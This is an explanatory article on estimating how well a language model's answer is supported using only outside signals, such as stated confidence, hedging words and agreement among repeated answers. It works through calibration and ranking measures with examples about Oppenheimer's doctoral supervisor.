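# Measuring how well a language model's answer is supported, using only signals visible from outside the model

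## What is being measured, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. Most people use such a model through a company's chat window or programming interface and receive the finished text. The weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input) stay on the company's servers.

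A language model's answer can read well and still be wrong, so researchers have built methods for estimating, from outside the model, how far to trust a single answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 of these methods on four models and four question-answering set-ups and found that none did best in every case.

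A method of this kind can produce a support score, which is a number computed from observable signals as a guide to epistemic support. Epistemic support is how good the grounds are for accepting an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true or how sure the model sounds.

### Four answers to one question

A user asks a language model who supervised the doctorate of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The correct answer is Max Born. James Franck, another professor, conducted the oral examination. The four answers below are invented, but a user could get answers like them.

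| Answer | Origin | True? | Support | On repetition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | A university record that names Born | Yes | Strong | Same answer | 85% |
| Max Born | A guess among German physicists of the period | Yes | Weak | Answer changes | 90% |
| James Franck | A respected reference work that confuses examiner and supervisor | No | Strong | Same answer | 70% |
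| Arnold Sommerfeld | No source at all | No | Weak | Same answer | 99% |

The documented answer and the lucky guess are both "Max Born", so a reader can't tell from the words alone that they differ in their grounds. The Franck answer is wrong, but a careful reader who looked it up in the reference work would have good reason to accept it. Support is always relative to some body of evidence, and the Franck answer loses most of its support once someone finds the university record.

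Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between factuality and faithfulness errors. A factuality error contradicts real-world facts or invents something that no source can confirm. A faithfulness error departs from the instructions, the supplied context or the model's own logic. If the user had pasted the faulty reference entry into the question, the answer "James Franck" would be faithful to the context but factually wrong.

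Each column of the table suggests a different score, and these scores rank the answers differently. Counting how often an answer recurs gives Sommerfeld and the documented Born the same score and the lucky Born a lower one. Asking the model for a percentage gives Sommerfeld the highest score. Searching for a credible source groups the documented Born with Franck, while checking an answer key groups the two Borns. In practice the four properties are often correlated, which is why outside signals carry any information. The strength of the correlation varies with the model and the questions, so a good result for one property is not yet evidence about another. Much of the research aims to measure correctness directly. Wang and Zhang, for example, describe the goal as a score for how likely an output is to be correct.

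A support score has to apply to one particular answer. Kang and colleagues distinguish a score for a question together with a particular answer from a score for the question alone. A question-level score measures how unreliable a model's replies to that question tend to be, so if the replies include both Born and Sommerfeld, both get the same score.

### What an outsider can record

An observable signal is anything that an outsider can record about an answer without access to the model's weights, activations or token probabilities. The main ones are:

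- the text of the answer, including its length, its hedges and any sources it cites
- the confidence that the model states, in words or as a number
- further answers to the same question
- answers to a reworded question, or to the same question with other material around it
- what other models answer
- what outside sources contain on the matter
- the record around the answer, such as the number of tokens used or a summary of the model's reasoning

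Token probabilities are a borderline case. Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: a black-box model gives out only its text, a gray-box model also gives out some internal signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access extends to hidden states, attention weights and parameters, which requires hosting the model oneself. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two levels and classifies token probabilities as white-box. These labels matter when comparing results. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread among repeated answers, is labelled gray-box in Kang and colleagues' survey, white-box in Ou and colleagues' and black-box in Wang and Zhang's, because one version weights the answers by their probabilities and another only counts them.

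Whether a developer can obtain token probabilities depends on the company and the model. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so their users cannot get token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but using it turns reasoning off. Anthropic provides a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability field there as always empty. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, a caller can get log probabilities for the tokens of both the answer and the reasoning before it, with up to 20 alternatives at each position.

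A provider can also withdraw access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Google's Gemini models on the company's Vertex AI platform. About a year later, a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply in the thread confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities. A forum reply is weak evidence of company policy, and this one does not cover Gemini 4. Still, anyone whose score relied on those probabilities would have had to rebuild it, while a score that uses only text would have kept working.

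Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but providers also differ in how much of it they show. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain in full. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes one that hides the raw reasoning but shows how many tokens it took and supplies a summary on request. Anthropic's interface can also return summarized thinking. A summary is a second text about the reasoning, so its features partly reflect the summarizer. OpenAI also lets a caller request the sources behind a web search and the results of a file search, both of which bear more directly on support.

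Outsiders now have less control over how much a model's answers vary. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, has no effect in DeepSeek's thinking mode. OpenAI tells developers to leave it out whenever reasoning is on, and Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject values below 1 when called through Anthropic's compatibility layer. Someone who repeats a question to one of these models sees how much the answers vary at the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

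### Missing knowledge and questions with many answers

Answers can vary because the model lacks a fact, or because the question has several acceptable answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with two sentences in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low probability is a warning, because the only right answer is "Sweden". If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%, the low probability need not be a warning, because the other 95% may be on words that would also be acceptable, such as "landscapes", "cities" or "people".

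Uncertainty from missing knowledge is epistemic, and better data or a better model can reduce it. Uncertainty from the openness of the question is aleatoric, and further training does not remove it. Kang and colleagues give a standard formula that splits the total:

total uncertainty = average entropy within each plausible model + mutual information between the answer and the choice of model

Entropy measures how spread out the probability is across possible answers. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The "plausible models" are all the models that the training data could reasonably have produced, each weighted by its probability. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average entropy of these models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the mutual information, which grows as their predictions differ more.

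The same total entropy can be entirely epistemic or entirely aleatoric. Suppose there are two equally plausible models, one that puts all its probability on "Born" and one that puts it all on "Sommerfeld". Each has an entropy of 0, but their equal mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it epistemic. If both models instead complete the sentence about Sweden with "lakes" half the time and "landscapes" the other half, the mixture again has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

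An outsider who repeats a question to one fixed model sees answers vary, but can't separate uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove. Ahdritz and colleagues could separate the two because they had more information than this outsider. They compared a small LLaMA model (from a Meta family whose weights are available) with a larger one, which they used as a proxy for what is knowable. In a Wikipedia passage about Oppenheimer, one of the places where the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models differed most was the supervisor's first name, for which the small model's most likely tokens were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert". Simple classifiers that read the small model's activations learned to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, even on kinds of text absent from their training.

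The same researchers tried a test that needs token probabilities but no activations. They put a completed sentence in front of the unfinished one and checked whether the model copied the completion. Copying suggests that the model treats the unfinished sentence as having one right completion. On LLaMA models and Wikipedia text, the test reached an AUROC of about 0.70 (0.5 is chance), compared with about 0.55 for simple entropy baselines. It failed on Pythia, another family of open models, because those models tended to repeat whatever came before.

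An outsider can still start by checking whether the question has more than one right answer. "Name a physicist who worked with Oppenheimer" has many, so a model may give a different answer each time and each may be well supported. Low agreement between answers counts against them only when the question has a single right answer.

Ou and colleagues consider the two-way split too crude for language models, because the two kinds of uncertainty mix as the model generates text token by token and are hard to separate. They instead sort uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities, or the decoding step that turns those probabilities into text. Their scheme suits an outsider, who can probe the input by rewording a question and the decoding by repeating it, though the parameters and token probabilities are mostly out of reach.

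Epistemic uncertainty and epistemic support are different concepts. In the formula above, low epistemic uncertainty means that the plausible models agree, but they can agree on a poorly supported answer, such as Sommerfeld.

### Entailment and the vocabulary of measurement

Comparing answers with each other or with a source requires a way to decide whether two texts make the same claim. The usual tool is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Max Born supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate, which he received in 1927" entails "Max Born supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate". The shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, because it does not give the year. Two texts have the same meaning when each entails the other.

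In practice a separate language model makes the judgment. Wang and Zhang describe the common procedure, natural language inference: a classifier reads one text as the premise and another as the hypothesis, and assigns probabilities to entailment, contradiction and neutrality (neither of the two). Because the relation has a direction, they run the classifier both ways and average:

entailment score = ½ × (probability that A entails B + probability that B entails A)

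If the classifier gave 0.95 for the long sentence entailing the short one and 0.15 for the reverse, the score would be their average, 0.55, which no longer shows which text claimed more. All of this requires only the text of the answers, not access to the model that wrote them. However, the classifier can make mistakes, and entailment does not establish truth, since even the faulty reference work entails "James Franck".

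Three terms from measurement theory apply to any score of this kind. The construct is the property the score is meant to measure, which can't be observed directly. Here, it is epistemic support. Reliability is how consistent the score is when the measurement is repeated. Validity is how well the evidence, of whatever type, justifies interpreting the score as a measure of its construct. For example, the number of letters in an answer is a perfectly reliable score, but it would take a good deal of evidence to show that it is a valid measure of support.

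### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

Most studies test a score by comparing it with an answer key. Wang and Zhang say that a score should rank correct answers above wrong ones and match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. An example with five answers can show how researchers measure each property.

| Score | Correct? | Squared error | Halved score | Squared error after halving |
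|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.3600 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.4900 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in all but one, where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

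Calibration error measures the match between scores and facts. The analyst sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average score|

With all five answers in one group, the average score is 0.7 and the share correct is 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.10. Splitting the top two answers into their own group gives gaps of 0.15 and about 0.27, and an error of 0.22. If every answer forms its own group, the error is 0.38. These differences come entirely from the grouping, since the scores are the same each time. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it, so a calibration error means little unless the grouping is reported too.

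The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.19

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a high score alone does not show which of the two is poor.

Halving all the scores doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 5/6. But the calibration error for a single group rises from 0.10 to 0.25, because the average score is now 0.35 while 60% of the answers are still correct. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 instead reduces the calibration error to zero, but the scores then can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

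| Measure | Original scores | Halved scores | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error, one group | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The right measure depends on the use. An editor with time to check the ten weakest answers out of a hundred needs only a good ranking. A clinic that wants to act without review on any answer scored above 0.95 needs the scores to match actual accuracy, so that answers scored 0.95 are correct about 95% of the time.

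All three measures judge a score by whether answers are correct, which is different from whether they are supported. For the four answers about Oppenheimer, a perfect support score would give high values to the documented Born and to Franck, and low values to the lucky Born and to Sommerfeld. Of the four pairs of a true and a false answer, it would order one correctly, order one wrongly, and tie on the other two, giving an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. These four cases are extreme, and lucky guesses and credible errors are presumably much rarer in ordinary sets of questions. But to the extent that they occur, a score that tracks support perfectly will fall short of a perfect AUROC, and a score with a higher AUROC may be tracking something other than support.

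## The confidence a model states

The easiest observable signal to collect is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A user can ask for it by adding a sentence to the question, and the model then gives its answer and the estimate in one reply. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. In their example, the model correctly answers 952 − 55 with 897 and gives its confidence as "61%" or "Medium".

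### Four ways to ask

Suppose the question is again who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate. The instructions below are simplified versions of the ones researchers use, and the replies are invented.

| Format | Instruction added to the question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Give your answer and the probability that it is correct. | Arnold Sommerfeld, 0.90 |
| Several candidates | Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is correct. | Arnold Sommerfeld, 0.75; Max Born, 0.35 |
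| Full distribution | Give up to four possible answers and "None of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. | Arnold Sommerfeld, 0.50; Max Born, 0.30; James Franck, 0.10; None of the above, 0.10 |
| Hedging words | Answer in one sentence and show in words how sure you are. | It was probably Arnold Sommerfeld. |

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format with several candidates, in which the guess with the highest probability becomes the answer. The two probabilities in the table add up to 1.10, but they should add up to at most 1 if only one candidate can be right. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) prevents this by requiring a full probability distribution, which adds up to 1 and includes a "None of the above" option for any answers the model can't list.

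Hedging words must first be converted into numbers. Wang and Zhang describe three ways: people assign a value to each phrase, researchers fit the values to answers already marked right or wrong, or a second language model assigns a number based on the phrase's context. The value of "probably" can therefore differ from study to study.

### Why the number may reflect style

A model writes "90%" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so the number need not come from a record of how often the model has been right. Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. A model can learn from its training text when people usually sound confident without learning whether their confidence is justified.

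*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's stated confidence can differ widely from its performance. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 guessed almost equally well, with average true probabilities of 53.0% and 54.5%, but Haiku stated 79.8% on average and Sonnet stated 53.1%. All of Haiku's numbers were rounded, as were all of GPT-4o's, compared with 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Differences in how the models state numbers may not explain the whole gap, because Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model and may have been better at working out the probabilities.

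A model can also take the number it states from its instructions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues used questions with four options and a confidence scale on which 25 meant a random guess. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Strong models tended to state 25% on these, apparently as a standard way of saying "I don't know", even though they picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time.

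### Why rival answers help

A model that rates a single answer can justify it without comparing it with others. If the model also has to list alternatives that would make the first answer wrong, and the probabilities must add up to a fixed total, any probability it gives to an alternative leaves less for the first answer. Psychologists have long used a similar technique, called considering the opposite, to correct people's judgements.

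Wang and colleagues compared the three numerical formats on three multiple-choice sets, two medical and one general, and two open-ended sets, one of trivia that takes several steps and one of medical cases. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Format | AUROC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | AUROC, open-ended | Calibration error, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
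| Two candidates | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Full distribution | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points between formats. The rise in AUROC means the rivals changed the order of the scores as well as their level. The three formats ranked in the same order on open-ended questions in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, with hedging words last.

Much of the benefit on multiple-choice questions comes from making the probabilities sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped this rule, GPT-4.1's calibration error rose from 0.14 to 0.22 and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Dividing each number by the total afterwards, which any outsider can do, lowered the error to 0.11 and raised AUROC to 0.75. This rescaling worked less well on open-ended questions, where it gave an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.72 when the model distributed the probability itself.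 The "None of the above" option also helped on these questions, especially for the small model Qwen3-4B, whose calibration error rose from 0.33 to 0.50 without it.

Asking a model for a distribution over rival answers, instead of a single confidence number, can also do harm. On olympiad mathematics, it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step derivation leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-mini got about 94% right, and its single confidence numbers were already close to that. Asking for a distribution raised its calibration error from 0.04 to 0.08.

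### Dividing by the confidence in rivals

A model that rates all the candidates in one reply can make the numbers add up to 1 even if they don't reflect its confidence in each candidate. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) therefore ask about each candidate in a separate prompt. Their method, DiNCo, is based on the idea that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept any claim it is shown about it. For example, a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

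DiNCo treats a total above 1 as a measure of this tendency and divides by it:

normalised confidence = stated confidence ÷ max(1, stated confidence + Σ rival's confidence × uniqueness × contradiction)

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 in Sommerfeld and, in a separate prompt, 0.6 in Born. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 1.5 lowers Sommerfeld's score to 0.6. This calculation assumes that the model inflates its confidence in every rival answer by about the same factor. If its underlying confidence was 0.6 in Sommerfeld and 0.4 in Born, inflating both by a factor of 1.5 would produce the stated numbers.

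The maximum in the formula prevents the division from raising a low score. If the model had given Sommerfeld 0.5 and Born 0.2, dividing by their sum of 0.7 would raise Sommerfeld to 0.71, even though the right answer may be missing from the list. DiNCo leaves the score at 0.5.

An entailment classifier produces the two weights. If the list of rivals contains both "Max Born" and "Professor Max Born", each gets a uniqueness weight of about one half, and the total stays at 1.5. Counting both in full would raise the total to 2.1 and give a score of 0.43. A candidate compatible with the answer, such as "a German physicist", gets a contradiction weight near 0. Without the two weights, the calibration error of the normalised score for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

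Most of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results use token probabilities, but they also tested a text-only version on SimpleQA, which consists of short, difficult factual questions. They compared it with confidences that the model gave to several candidates in one reply. For GPT-4.1, normalisation cut the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.21, but AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.61. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.60. Normalisation brought the stated confidences closer to the model's actual accuracy, but barely changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The full DiNCo score also uses agreement among repeated answers.

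Normalisation can't expose a mistake that the model holds consistently. If it gives Sommerfeld 0.99 and rejects every rival, the score stays at 0.99.

### Hedging words as a signal

A phrase such as "fairly certain" could be informative even if a model uses it differently from people, as long as the model uses it consistently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They gave each phrase a value equal to the share of answers containing it that were correct. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20, so the phrase got a value of 64.5%. They calculated these values for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open-weight models on seven datasets, whose subjects included general knowledge, school mathematics, medicine and law.

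The values fitted to the hedges had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on the other datasets. When the researchers asked the models for a number instead, the error was 16.6 points. The comparison within a dataset favours the hedges, because the researchers fitted the hedges' values to marked answers but left the models' numbers unadjusted. Even so, GPT-4o's raw numbers had a slightly lower error than its fitted hedges, at 7.6 points against 8.6.

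The value of a phrase largely followed how well the model did on the dataset overall (an average correlation of 0.76), so the low error within a dataset does not necessarily mean that the phrases separate right answers from wrong ones. The order of the phrases in one dataset was only weakly related to their order in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times, so rare phrases do not explain the weak relation.

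Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether hedges track the model's own confidence, regardless of whether its answers are correct. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. To measure confidence, they took further answers to the same question and had another language model check how many contradicted the original sentence. If two of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They call this "internal confidence", although it uses neither activations nor token probabilities. They defined the value of a hedge as the average confidence of the sentences that contained it.

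For GPT-5, these values were off by 0.11 on average within a dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. With that category included, the order of the hedges carried over much better than in the earlier study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An outsider can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges at all than from which hedge it uses. The models in this study had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so the absence of a hedge may mean less in ordinary use.

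### How far to trust the numbers of recent models

*ConfidenceBench* provides the best case for relying on stated confidence. In it, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so its stated confidence must have carried information about individual questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a similar Brier score, 0.105, despite getting only 70.5% right.

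Scores on the same test also varied widely between models. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 12 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while weaker models were usually off by 70 to 90 points.

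Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a large difference in how two leading models state confidence. He asked each model 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents to search, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, 21 of which the grader marked wrong. Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller.

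*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and stated a probability for each before trying. It settled nine of the 87 valid problems.

| Models and task | Average stated confidence | Correct |
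|---|---|---|
| 11 models from 2024–25, six question sets (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 79% |
| The same models, lifespan guesses with the narrowest margin (Michael and colleagues) | 34% | 10% |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only (Sánchez) | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only (Sánchez) | 98% | 83% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |

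The conjecture figures are forecasts, which may behave differently from confidence in a finished answer. They still had some value for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate.

Overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder because stated confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on logic questions from a law school admission test, but underconfidence on easier science and reading questions. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would correct the overall average but increase the underconfidence on the easier questions.

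An outsider who has marked answers to similar questions can instead replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence level. For GPT-5.6-sol on the financial documents, this would turn nearly every score into about 83%, so the scores would still barely help a reader find the 21 answers marked wrong.

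## Agreement among repeated answers

A model that states 98% confidence in nearly every answer may still give a different answer when asked the same question again. Repeating the question therefore gives an outsider a signal that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumption behind scores based on this signal: the more an answer differs from the model's other answers to the same question, the more likely it is to be wrong.

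The assumption fits arbitrary errors, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. Repeating the question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

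### From ten answers to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, each time in a new conversation and with random sampling. At temperature 0 there is nothing to measure, as Lin, Trivedi and Sun note in *Generating with Confidence* (2023).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers.
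4. Report the largest of these shares, which is the agreement share, or combine all of them into the semantic entropy.

The entailment check has to include the question. "Paris" on its own makes no claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed the second. Comparing numbers or multiple-choice options doesn't require a language model. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extracted the final answer with a simple program that treats 26 and 26.00 as equal.

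The formula for semantic entropy, in the version that needs only text, is:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of group × natural logarithm of share)

Suppose a model answers the question about Oppenheimer's supervisor ten times, naming Born six times, Sommerfeld three times and Franck once.

| Group | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Arnold Sommerfeld | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
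| James Franck | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The agreement share is 0.6 and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), or about 1.30 bits. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 nats, its maximum, if all ten differed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.61 here.

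Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the four answers that don't name Born each named a different person, the agreement share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

Both numbers are scores for the whole question. Bouchard and Chauhan's exact-match rate scores one answer by comparing it with the others. If a user received "Arnold Sommerfeld", two of the other nine answers match, so the rate is 0.22. For "Max Born", the rate is 0.56. Lin and colleagues found that scores for individual answers generally predicted correctness better than one score for the whole question.

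A few repeated answers can produce only a few possible scores. Five answers can split in seven ways, from all the same to all different, so their entropy can take only seven values: 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61. Arana and colleagues argue that the most informative difference is between full agreement and any disagreement, which five answers can show.

### What one wrong grouping does

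Suppose two of the six Born answers add that Oppenheimer received his doctorate in 1927. A strict classifier separates these two from the other four, even though the question asked only for a name. A lax classifier might group the Sommerfeld answers with the Born answers.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Agreement share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Born answers split by detail | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
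| Born and Sommerfeld merged | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of the split. LLaMA 2 sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The classifier treated the year and the full date as different answers, so the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Merging can happen because two answers that each match a third don't always match each other. Lin and colleagues put two answers together if the classifier finds entailment more probable than contradiction in both directions. Under that rule, "a German physicist" might match both "Max Born" and "Arnold Sommerfeld", although the two names contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, so the grouping can also depend on the order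 of the answers.

### Scores without hard groups

Two answers can partly agree. Asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" one time and "Greece" another, which Lin and colleagues describe as neither the same nor completely different. A graded score accounts for this by averaging the classifier's probabilities rather than reducing each one to a match or mismatch.

Each entry in the table below is the entailment score for two answers. The 0.55 comes from the earlier example of an answer with and without the year, and the other values are invented.

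| | Max Born | Max Born, in 1927 | Arnold Sommerfeld | Row total ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | 1 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Max Born, in 1927 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Arnold Sommerfeld | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.35 |

The average pairwise entailment is the mean of the three scores between different answers, (0.55 + 0.02 + 0.02) ÷ 3 = 0.20. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes LUQ, a method of this type for long texts that uses the classifier's probabilities without converting them into yes-or-no decisions. With hard groups, the entropy for these three answers would be 0.64 if the two Born answers shared a group and 1.10 if they didn't. A small change in the classifier's probability could cause that jump in entropy, but it would change the average only slightly.

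Lin and colleagues' degree measure treats the answers as points in a graph, with the entailment scores as the strengths of the links between them. The degree of an answer is the sum of its links, including a link of 1 to itself:

score of an answer = degree ÷ number of answers

uncertainty of the question = 1 − average score of its answers

The last column of the table gives the scores of the three answers. Both Born answers score higher than Sommerfeld, and the question's uncertainty is 0.54. Bhattacharjya and colleagues point out that the degree score is equivalent to the average similarity between one answer and the others. Average pairwise entailment and the degree measure will therefore rank questions identically if they use the same entailment scores and the same number of answers. The degree measure has the practical advantage of also scoring each answer.

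Lin and colleagues also use the graph to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain, based on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If every link is either 0 or 1, the estimate equals the number of groups. With graded links, it can fall between whole numbers. The estimate was slightly above 2 for ten answers about which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and almost 6 for ten answers about what caused the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death.

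### Long answers, claim by claim

Two biographies of Oppenheimer will rarely entail each other as wholes, even if they don't disagree about anything. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, therefore scores each sentence separately. In the version that Wang and Zhang tested, the user generates several more answers to the same prompt. A classifier then reads each new answer as the premise and a sentence from the original as the hypothesis:

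sentence score = average over new answers of [contradiction ÷ (contradiction + entailment)]

A high score suggests that a sentence may be wrong. Suppose the original biography says that Sommerfeld supervised the doctorate, and three of five new biographies name Born. If the five ratios are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the sentence scores 0.59. A sentence that all five support might score 0.05, so an editor would know to check the Sommerfeld sentence first.

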